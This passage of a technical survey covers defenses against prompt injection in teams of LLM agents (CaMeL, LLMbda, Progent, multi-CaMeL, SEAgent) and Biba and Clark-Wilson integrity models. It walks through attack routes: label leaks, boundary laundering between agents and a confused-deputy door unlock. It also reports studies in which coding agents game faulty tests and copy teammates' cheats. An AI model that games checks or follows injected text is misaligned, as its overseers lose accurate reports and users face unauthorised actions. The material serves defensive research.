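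Noninterference is a stricter property under which untrusted data may not even choose between branches. Let A(t, u) be the trusted actions an agent takes when its trusted input is t and its untrusted input is u. Noninterference requires that, for every t, u and u′,

A(t, u) = A(t, u′)

In other words, replacing one web page with another must not change any trusted action. The plan above fails this test because a page with a price of $120 leads to a different action than one with a price of $160.

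| What a web page might do | Control-flow integrity alone | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Add a payment that was not in the plan | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Decide whether a planned order goes ahead | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Change the account that a planned payment goes to | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Change a summary that the software labels untrusted | Allowed | Allowed |

CaMeL's policies are meant to handle the third row. Noninterference covers that row without a separate policy. But because the order in the user's original request depends on a web price, noninterference also blocks that request unless someone first endorses the price.

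Costa and colleagues decided that noninterference was too strict for secrecy. Once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets, noninterference would in effect ban every later tool call that an outsider could observe. FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It prevents secret data from flowing directly into a public place, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn a little about the secrets that influenced those choices. Web browsers make a similar compromise.

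Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, takes a stricter approach to integrity. A tool's name can come letter for letter from a trusted list even when an attacker's bug report led the model to pick it. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes keeping two separate records, one of what influenced each important part of a tool call and one of what influenced the decision to make the call, repeat it or time it. If untrusted text appears in either record without a specific release, the software refuses the call. This covers the first three rows of the table for the actions the software checks, though Santos-Grueiro does not claim noninterference inside the model.

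Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A language model's output is random, so they adapted the definition to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single runs.

The theorem also has an exception. Untrusted data may affect whether a program finishes, and a program stopped by a check counts as unfinished. The probabilities of the trusted outcomes may therefore differ between two web pages, but half the sum of the absolute differences is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. If the program fails to finish 10% of the time with one page and 2% of the time with the other, the limit is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 percentage points. If it always finishes with both pages, the probabilities are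 the same.

### Flows that CaMeL's interpreter missed

Proofs of this kind are useful because label tracking is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's interpreter, and the main one involves an implicit flow. In an implicit flow, data affects which steps a program runs, so the result reveals something about the data even though the program doesn't copy it, as it would in an explicit flow.

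The example is a program meant to reveal to an outsider whether a bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the obvious version, which sends an email if the balance is high, because the decision to send depends directly on a secret. It doesn't block the longer version below, which uses two extra variables, "rich" and "tmp".

| Step | If the balance is high | If the balance is low |
|---|---|---|
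| Set "rich" and "tmp" to true. | Both are public. | Both are public. |
| If the balance is high, set "tmp" to false. | "tmp" is false and secret. | The step does not run, so "tmp" is true and public. |
| If "tmp" is true, set "rich" to false. | The step does not run, so "rich" is true and public. | "rich" is false and public. |
| If "rich" is true, send the email. | The interpreter sends it. | The interpreter does not send it. |

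In both cases "rich" ends up with a public label, yet its value shows whether the balance is high. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs, and here the information comes from a branch that did not run. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s. The example concerns secrecy, but an interpreter that fails to lower a trust label would make the same mistake.

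A second leak comes from the way CaMeL retries a failed program. The retry loop runs outside the interpreter, and each new attempt starts with clean labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. The loop can repeat the test with a different threshold each time, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number among a million. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this, but without a formal guarantee.

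Garby and colleagues also found a simpler bug. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter can treat the result as trusted.

An attacker cannot exploit the first two leaks just by putting such a program on a web page, because CaMeL's planning model never reads the page. These leaks matter more if the planning model is faulty or the user pastes the attacker's text into the request. The bug with inserted text is more worrying, because an ordinary plan might trigger it by accident.

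LLMbda closes the first gap by stopping any program that tries to change a public part of the conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. The retry loop runs inside the language, so the labels carry over from one attempt to the next. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorems for the same interpreter that runs the agents.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. This is partly because its planning model is allowed to endorse particular pieces of outside data before reading any of them. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Noninterference does not prevent such attacks once the plan has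 endorsed the file.

### Fixed attacks and the Progent test

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have mostly tested these defenses on fixed attacks written before the defense existed. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong in such tests.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks have become a weak test in other ways too. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, the attack needs a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so any agent that plans before it reads untrusted text should resist. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels and policies. Newer models also ignore the standard injections on their own. On the Slack tasks, CaMeL, like ELBA, resisted every injection with its policies off.

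The objection is weaker against label checks than against the defenses that failed. Those defenses relied on a model to recognize or resist malicious text, so an attacker could keep rewording the text until it worked. A label check gives the same result however the attacker words the page. The attacker has to find a mistaken label, a bug such as the ones in CaMeL's interpreter, or a harmful action that the policy permits. Zhou and colleagues' forced injections made the attacker's text the sub-agent's only instruction. This is a fairer test of label checks because it assumes that the model already follows the attacker's instructions, though it does not test whether the labels are right.

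Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe Research ran a small test of their own on a different defense, Progent. Progent has rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Software enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request and can loosen them after seeing the results of tool calls. In Biba's terms, the model that writes the rules reads down. LaunchSafe wrote an adaptive attack for this weak point. It presents the harmful action as a routine step that someone has already authorized, to get the model to add it to the rules.

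The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. LaunchSafe used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and ran the test three times.

| Environment | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: Progent | Attack success: Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed: no defense | Tasks completed: Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
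| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard one. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

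An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard attack is probably a poor attack. LaunchSafe suggests that the disguise made the instruction sound less urgent, so the agent was less likely to follow it. LaunchSafe did not try the disguised attack on the undefended agent, which would have helped to show how much of the result was due to the defense and how much to a weak attack. It also used a single handwritten template, whereas the attackers who broke the earlier defenses kept adjusting their text based on the results.

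The choice of model limits the test further. Qwen2.5-7B carried out none of the workspace attacks even without a defense, so a third of the test could not show whether Progent works. A more capable model might detect more attacks, but it would also be better at carrying out the complicated ones it missed. The three runs gave similar results, which shows that the test is repeatable, but they provide little evidence about other models or attacks.

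The result also provides little evidence about CaMeL or FIDES, because Progent checks a tool's name and arguments but does not track where the arguments came from. LaunchSafe suggests next trying an attack that uses only permitted actions. For the purchasing team, such an attack could be a fake shop's advertisement.

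## Passing work between agents

CaMeL and FIDES each protect a single agent. In a team, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that untrusted text can become a trusted instruction as it passes between agents, even when every agent runs CaMeL. They call this boundary laundering.

The team has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, which can send emails and Slack messages. All three run on GPT-5.2 and use CaMeL's split between a planning model and a quarantined model, with CaMeL's policies on tool arguments turned off. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

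1. The orchestrator asks the database agent for the records. The database agent's planning model writes a short program that fetches them, and it never sees the result.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarizes the records. The interpreter stores the summary in a variable, so the orchestrator's planning model doesn't see it either.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a request to send it to Julie, and passes the whole text to the notification agent.
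4. The notification agent treats this text as a request from its user. Its planning model reads all of it, including the attacker's instruction, and writes a program that messages Julie and also emails the attacker.

The orchestrator and the database agent run the same programs with or without the attack, so someone who checked either one alone would find nothing wrong. The orchestrator's interpreter has a record that the summary came from the database, but this label is lost at step 3, when the notification agent receives the summary as plain text with a user's authority.

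The purchasing team could fail in the same way if the planner's program pasted the web agent's note into an order for the payments agent. Biba's invocation rule would allow the call, because the planner's planning model has never read the note and both agents are still at level 3. The order is at level 0 because it contains level 0 text, but the payments agent cannot detect this.

Protecting each agent separately does stop some attacks on teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tried an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, in which text in a public database prompts a database agent to query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials because it has to change the plan of the agent that fetched the text, which CaMeL prevents.

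### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They consider teams in which every agent except the top one has a single parent, which calls it as a tool and acts as its user. If such a team has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the team lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it.

The proof needs what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts. Other agents that an agent can call count as its tools.

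- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent use the tool and return the result.
- For any two of its tools, which may be the same tool twice, some instruction makes the agent use the first and then send the second something that depends on the result.

An agent A that has the untrusted tool must have a child or a parent, because the team has at least two agents.

1. If A has a child, some instruction makes A use the tool and then give the child an instruction that depends on the result. The child bases its plan on that instruction, so untrusted data has shaped the plan.
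2. If A has a parent, some instruction makes the parent ask A for the tool's result and then call A again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. Untrusted data has now shaped A's second plan.

In the second case, an agent's own earlier answer can be used to attack it. Suppose the planner asks the web agent for the cheapest chair and then asks it to find reviews of that chair. If the planner copies the chair's name from the first answer into the second request, whoever wrote the web page the name came from has written part of the web agent's instructions.

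The claim is only that some request exposes the team. The assumption is mild, because looking something up and passing it on is much of what teams of agents are for. A team would be exempt only if something prevented its agents from putting a tool's result into an instruction.

### Two channels in multi-CaMeL

Multi-CaMeL does this. A parent's message to a child has two parts, an instruction in ordinary language and a set of named values. The child's planning model receives the instruction but not the values. Its program can fetch a value while it runs, just as it would fetch a web page. In the example with Julie, the instruction would be to send her the text stored under a certain name, and the parent would pass the summary separately under that name.

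Peters-Gill and colleagues tell the parent to use the second channel for anything that came from a tool, but a planning model might ignore this, so the interpreter enforces two rules:

- An instruction to another agent may not depend on the output of any tool.
- A value keeps its record of sources and permitted readers when it passes from one agent to another.

The first rule alone gives the whole team control-flow integrity. Each agent's plan depends only on its instruction and other trusted information, and each instruction depends only on the parent's plan, so every plan traces back to the user's request. The second rule lets a company apply its policies across the team. For example, a payments agent could require that an account number come from the company's records, even if the number had passed through several agents.

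The first rule is less selective than one based on integrity levels because it covers every tool, including trusted ones. The planner could not write an instruction that named a supplier from the company's own records and would have to send the name as a value instead.

Multi-CaMeL does not provide noninterference, since a web page can still determine which of two prepared instructions a parent sends. It also builds on CaMeL's interpreter and inherits the main gap that Garby and colleagues found there. The interpreter does not track information from a branch that did not run, so an instruction could depend on a tool's output without the interpreter tracking that dependence. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop because it does not retry failed programs.

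### What multi-CaMeL stopped and what it cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to test teams of agents. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides each environment's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. In the banking environment, for example, one agent handles payments, another reads files and a third manages the user's account. Without a defense, the five models completed about 68% of harmless tasks on average in both versions, so dividing the tools did not make these tasks harder overall.

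The table gives attack success rates, based on 949 attacks for each model and setup.

| Model | No defense | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents was a case of boundary laundering. Only about nine succeeded in 4,745 runs, all with two older models, so the case for multi-CaMeL rests more on the argument about its two channels than on these counts. The benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit messages between agents, so an attacker who knew about boundary laundering would probably succeed more often against these agents.

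In one of the nine, the user asked for feedback on the websites of two people, Dora and Eve. The orchestrator pasted the text of Dora's page into its instruction to the Slack agent, which then sent the attacker's link to a third person. Multi-CaMeL resisted a similar attack on the same task, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed. But the orchestrator had written the feedback into its program before any agent opened the websites. In that feedback, it praised the "clean design" of Dora's page, which contained her name, her email address and the attacker's text. A completion rate can therefore overstate the usefulness of an agent that has to plan before it reads.

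They also used AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment in which an orchestrator directs four specialists. They excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, usually because the data did not exist, and kept the other 112. The table shows the share of harmless tasks that each team completed.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no defense | AssetOpsBench: each agent protected | AssetOpsBench: multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no defense | MultiAgentDojo: each agent protected | MultiAgentDojo: multi-CaMeL |
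|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 points from protecting each agent and a further 0.85 from multi-CaMeL. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL, and a company that already accepts that loss would give up little more by securing the messages between agents, at least with a strong model.

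Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional loss modest, but this is less true of weaker models. GPT-4.1 lost a further 16.1 points on AssetOpsBench, while Flash Lite gained 6.3, which reduced the average loss. The researchers point out that the confidence intervals for the two protected setups overlap for every model, but overlap is a weak test of whether the setups differ. If the two sets of runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4.1's only about 1.4% of the time. On MultiAgentDojo, the average additional loss was 8.7 points, on top of the 23.5 points lost by protecting each agent. Fable 5's scores there are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a test of prompt injection. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 84.4% in both protected setups.

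Most failures happened because a planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Another kind, more specific to teams, happens when an agent cannot find data for the machine or dates it was asked about and returns data for similar ones instead. The orchestrator's program then continues as if it had received the data it requested. Similarly, the supplier agent might return a quotation for a slightly different chair, and the planner's program would order that chair. Integrity rules do not prevent this, because the quotation's label is correct.

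### Teams that are not trees

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only teams shaped like a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. The purchasing team is a tree if the planner calls the other four agents and they never call each other. If the records agent could also question the supplier agent, the supplier agent would have two parents. Its context might then still contain untrusted text from the first parent's task when the second parent called it. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest starting the agent afresh for each new parent, but they have not built or tested this.

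Teams that use a shared memory or a message board are harder to protect, because information can circle back to where it started and there may be no single agent at the top. Peters-Gill and colleagues think that in these teams, too, information should not become more trusted just by passing from one agent to another. They leave the proof for such teams to future work.

Passing work between agents is difficult partly because permissions and information travel differently. *Airlock* (2026), a system for containing damage in teams of agents, describes authority as flowing down a tree of delegation and the influence of data as spreading across a wider graph. The tree shows who may give the payments agent orders, but not everything that may have influenced those orders. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore treats every message from a sub-agent as data and never as authorization. Permission to act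 comes only from a signed record that the agents do not control.

### The confused deputy

A program with few permissions can sometimes get a more powerful program to act for it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) demonstrates it with a household assistant whose agents broadcast their messages to each other. The user installs a web-search agent from an outside developer. This agent cannot control the front door, but its hidden instructions make it request that the door be unlocked before each search. When the user searches, the smart-lock agent receives the request and unlocks the door. A search agent without hidden instructions could make the same request after reading a page that contains a prompt injection.

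Biba's invocation rule would forbid this request because the search agent is less trusted than the smart-lock agent. Ji and colleagues' defense, SEAgent, lets the request through but blocks what follows from it. SEAgent labels each agent, database and tool's output as either "trusted" or "unfiltered", and rates each tool by how much harm it could do. Agents cannot change their own labels, because SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control.

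While the agents work on a request, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every transfer of information. Before a tool runs, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a tool of moderate or high sensitivity if any path leads to it from an unfiltered agent, however many other agents are in between. Here the path runs from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the tool that unlocks the door, so the door stays locked.

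SEAgent's rule resembles the low-water mark, because anything that receives information from an unfiltered source loses access to sensitive tools. It does not require the agents to be arranged in a tree. Its disadvantage is that it checks whether information could have reached a tool, not how the tool uses it. It forbids a path from a web search to a payment even if the web page is honest and supplies only the price. Multi-CaMeL could allow that payment, because its planner would have included it in the plan before any agent read the page.

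In Ji and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. But AgentDojo tests single agents, and the researchers found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they relied on the front-door case.

The test of SEAgent's usefulness in teams also leaves out access control. The travel and mortgage tasks ran without labels or policies because the tools were only simulated. Mortgage task completion rose from 52.5% without SEAgent to 63.1% with it, but SEAgent had no rules to apply. How much SEAgent's rules would hinder a team is therefore unknown.

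A separate test with a single agent produced two false alarms. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then reach the same tools through an edited page. SEAgent also allows any action that matches none of its rules, so actions go unchecked if an operator forgets to write a rule for them.

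### Signed messages and scoped privileges

A team can also record where each message came from and limit the tools each agent may use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested both on a team of six agents that analyzes companies' financial filings: an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieving documents, running code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. The table gives the attack success rates for each route into the team. The baseline already includes written instructions to reject unauthorized requests.

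| Defense | The user's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | The orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters between agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
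| All four defenses | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defenses together cut the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the bottom row with the same weights that give 31.2% produces 3.2%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, though the improvement is large either way.

Limiting each agent's tools stopped agents from using tools outside their roles, but it did nothing to stop attacks through messages between agents, which still succeeded 31% of the time. These attacks can work because of the confused deputy problem. An attacker who wants a payment does not need the web agent to have a payment tool if the web agent can persuade the payments agent to make the payment.

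The effect of signed messages is harder to explain. Each message carries a signature and a list of the agents that contributed to it, and the receiver sets aside any message without a valid signature, which stops an outsider from forging one. But in Paul and Nandy's opening example, a compliance agent reads an injected instruction and then sends the orchestrator an approval. The signature on that approval would be valid because the compliance agent really did send it. The list of contributors might help if the receiver trusted a message less when its sources were untrusted, but Paul and Nandy do not describe such a rule.

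Safin and colleagues tested this weakness. In their team of agents, an executor acts only on approvals with a signed token. They gave the signing key to a compromised validator, which let it forge approvals with matching tokens. Their separate authorization check compares each action with a fixed list, so it does not depend on the validator.

Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three rates. Current models would probably resist more of these attacks, but the researchers expect attackers who adapt to the defenses to succeed more often than the fixed set of attacks in the study. The differences between the columns are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

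### Cheating among equals

All these defenses try to stop less trusted material from influencing more trusted agents. Agents at the same level may read and change one another's work, so a fault in one can spread to the rest without breaking any of Biba's rules.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with agents that write code. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

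In some experiments, the agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check marked a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
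| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that had gone to an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. No attacker was involved, and no agent read anything from a lower level. If the company put all its coding agents at level 3, the cheat would be level 3 work from a level 3 agent. Such a cheat is an internal threat in Biba's terms, and he left such threats to verification.

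The label "accepted" made the problem worse. It implied that the work could be trusted, but it came from a check that the cheat had already got past. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked "accepted". Even a description of the check could prompt cheating. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Among agents that had an empty record and were not told this, only 4 of 68 cheated.

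Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and no work carried an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always persist.

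Models differ greatly in how often they copy another agent's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied a different cheat, a settings file that makes the testing software report failures as passes. After seeing five programs from an agent trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. A model that resists one kind of cheating may therefore copy another.

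Cheats of this kind also spread through shared memory and written plans. On hard problems, they sometimes passed along a chain of agents after the agent that started them had left. Another trick, which ends the test run early and reports success, became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents as the code gained more persuasive justifications. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that goals and ideas can spread similarly through ordinary messages and files, but did not spread to agents explicitly warned about them.

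Integrity levels could help with cheats that somebody catches, but not with those that pass review. If a reviewer rejects a program, the software can lower the program's level, and "no read-down" then hides it from the rest of the team. In Vaid's experiment, the rejected programs stayed in view, and about a third of the agents that saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the rejected programs would stop the spread.

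### Compartments within a level

Biba's compartments could limit the spread of cheats that nobody catches. One label, with rank r₁ and compartments C₁, is at or below another if both its rank and its set are:

(r₁, C₁) ≤ (r₂, C₂) if r₁ ≤ r₂ and C₁ ⊆ C₂

Suppose one agent at rank 3 has the compartment set {A} and another at the same rank has {B}. Neither set contains the other, so under strict integrity neither agent may read the other's work. Two more agents at rank 3 can connect them, a dispatcher with both compartments and a collector with none.

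| Agent | Compartments | May read work labeled | May write to places labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B}, {A}, {B}, none |
| Worker A | {A} | {A}, {A, B} | {A}, none |
| Worker B | {B} | {B}, {A, B} | {B}, none |
| Collector | None | {A, B}, {A}, {B}, none | None |

Work can pass from the dispatcher to the workers and from the workers to the collector, but not between workers or in the reverse direction. If worker A cheats, this can affect the collector but not worker B. In the purchasing team, the planner could have the compartments "planning" and "payments", and the payments agent only "payments". The planner could then send orders to the payments agent, but a faulty payments agent could not change the plan. The payments agent also could not send the planner a confirmation, so another agent would have to report to the user.

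Compartments limit how far a cheat can spread, but they don't stop agents from starting one. If a company splits 256 agents into 16 sealed groups of 16, each agent's work can reach 15 others instead of 255. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of cheating without an example, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, across the whole team, and 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, in any one group. At 33%, the rate in the first round of one of Vaid's team experiments, nearly every group would produce its own cheat. Agents that share a model may also fail together on the same problem, which would make the groups less independent than this calculation assumes.

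None of these studies tested sealed groups. The closest evidence comes from Vaid's experiments, which compared two kinds of network. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another, and 34% in networks where the links were random. The clustered networks still had links between clusters, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of this size.

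Starting a new agent for each task may limit how much cheating carries over from one task to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty.

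A company could also wait until something goes wrong before creating a boundary. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) restricts the affected branch of a team and evaluates unrelated branches separately, so one compromised agent does not stop all the others. However, it relies on another system to detect the problem, and cheating that everyone accepts may go undetected.

Permanent boundaries raise the question of which links to cut. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) found in *MESA* that the most dangerous 20% of channels between agents accounted for more than half of successful attacks on average. Their method ranks channels without examples of attacks. In a customer-service team, monitoring the top 10% covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. But the method ranks channels partly by how much the team's accuracy falls when each one is removed, so the channels most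 worth cutting may also be the ones the team most needs.

Compartments also block helpful messages. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. Agents that cannot read work from other compartments cannot read warnings from them either, unless the warnings come from an agent such as the dispatcher.

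## Raising the level of untrusted information

To buy the cheapest chairs, the purchasing team must let something from a web page influence the payments agent. This requires endorsement, a controlled step that raises the integrity level of information. In a doctoral dissertation, Cecchetti describes endorsement as "treating inputs as more trusted than their source" and considers it necessary in real systems. The difficulty is deciding who may endorse information, and on what evidence.

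### Certified procedures and separate duties

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military security policy focused on preventing disclosure, while businesses often cared most about preventing fraud and errors in their data. They took their model from bookkeeping. Their paper appears in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989).

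Clark and Wilson divide data into two kinds. Constrained data, such as a company's accounts, must always satisfy certain rules. Unconstrained data is everything else, including whatever someone types at a keyboard. Only certified programs may change constrained data. A clerk who writes a check, for example, runs a program that enters it in both the cash account and the accounts payable, so the books still balance.

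Unconstrained data can become constrained data only through a certified program. The person who certifies the program must show that, for every possible input, it either makes a valid change or rejects the input. For the chairs, the program might accept an offer only if the price is a positive number below $150 and the seller is on the approved list. It would reject the attacker's account number, but it would accept a false price of $120.

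A program cannot check whether any chairs have arrived, so Clark and Wilson also divide duties between people. In their example, different people authorize a purchase, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorize the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a fictitious company, and the books would still balance. Similarly, whoever certifies a program is not allowed to run it.

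Biba's model specifies which subjects may change an object, but not how they may change it. Clark and Wilson's rules add this control by specifying which user may run which program on which data. The rules also make endorsement part of the model. Clark and Wilson write that under Biba's rules, only a security officer or a trusted process could turn unconstrained data into constrained data. They call this "clearly unrealistic" because entering data is the most common thing a computer system does.

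Dividing duties may protect a team of agents less than a team of people. Four employees would have to conspire to pay a fictitious company, but four agents running on the same model might all accept the same forged invoice. The division helps more if the agents also use separate sources. For example, the agent that records deliveries could read the warehouse's log but never the supplier's messages.

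Certification is also harder for language models. Clark and Wilson found it complex and error-prone even for ordinary programs, and nobody can certify a language model for every possible input. Endorsement therefore needs a basis other than a model's assessment of a web page. Researchers have tried restricting answers, limiting the total information disclosed, requiring independent sources to agree, and requiring human approval.

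### A restricted answer

Suppose the company keeps a level 3 list of 16 approved suppliers and their bank details, and the user asks for the cheapest chairs that any of them sells. A quarantined model, which can read the web but cannot act, compares the offers and returns a number from 1 to 16. Ordinary software checks that the number is in that range, looks up the supplier and gives the order to the payments agent.

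A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the supplier's number carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits from the web to the payments agent. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can pick the worst of the 16 suppliers. They cannot choose a supplier outside the list, change an account number or exceed the $6,000 cap, because the list and the cap are at level 3. If the best offer is $4,800, the company overpays by at most $1,200 and may also get worse chairs.

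The company has to finalize the list before the quarantined model reads anything, or the attacker could add an option. The attacker may also be one of the 16 approved suppliers, since one with high prices has a reason to plant text that wins it the order.

The company needs to consider whether it could tolerate the worst option on the list, because the number of bits in an answer does not measure the possible harm. "Should the team cancel all its open orders?" has a one-bit answer, but the wrong answer could do far more harm than a bad choice of supplier.

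Several harmless answers can also add up to a harmful one. A ten-digit account number contains about 33.2 bits, so a planner that asked 34 yes-or-no questions about a page could learn the attacker's account number one bit at a time.

### A limit on the total

*Trident* (2026) presents a system that limits how much a planner can learn from untrusted data over a whole task. Like CaMeL, it uses a planner and a quarantined model. A third model writes the rules for the task from the user's request and other trusted material, before any model reads untrusted data.

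The planner can ask the quarantined model questions, and software counts each answer against an "influence budget". A separate "feedback budget" applies when the planner learns whether a query or tool call succeeded, if untrusted data could have affected the outcome.

| What the planner learns | Possible values | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an email contains an invoice | 2 | 1 bit of influence |
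| Which of 16 suppliers sent it, or none of them | 17 | log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits of influence |
| How many chairs are in stock, from 0 to 40 | 41 | log₂ 41 ≈ 5.36 bits of influence |
| Whether a payment went through | 2 | 1 bit of feedback |
| That the software has stored an account number, without seeing the number | Hidden | None |

Hidden values don't lower the planner's integrity level because the planner handles only their names, as in CaMeL. The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool, and the tool's rules determine whether it accepts untrusted values.

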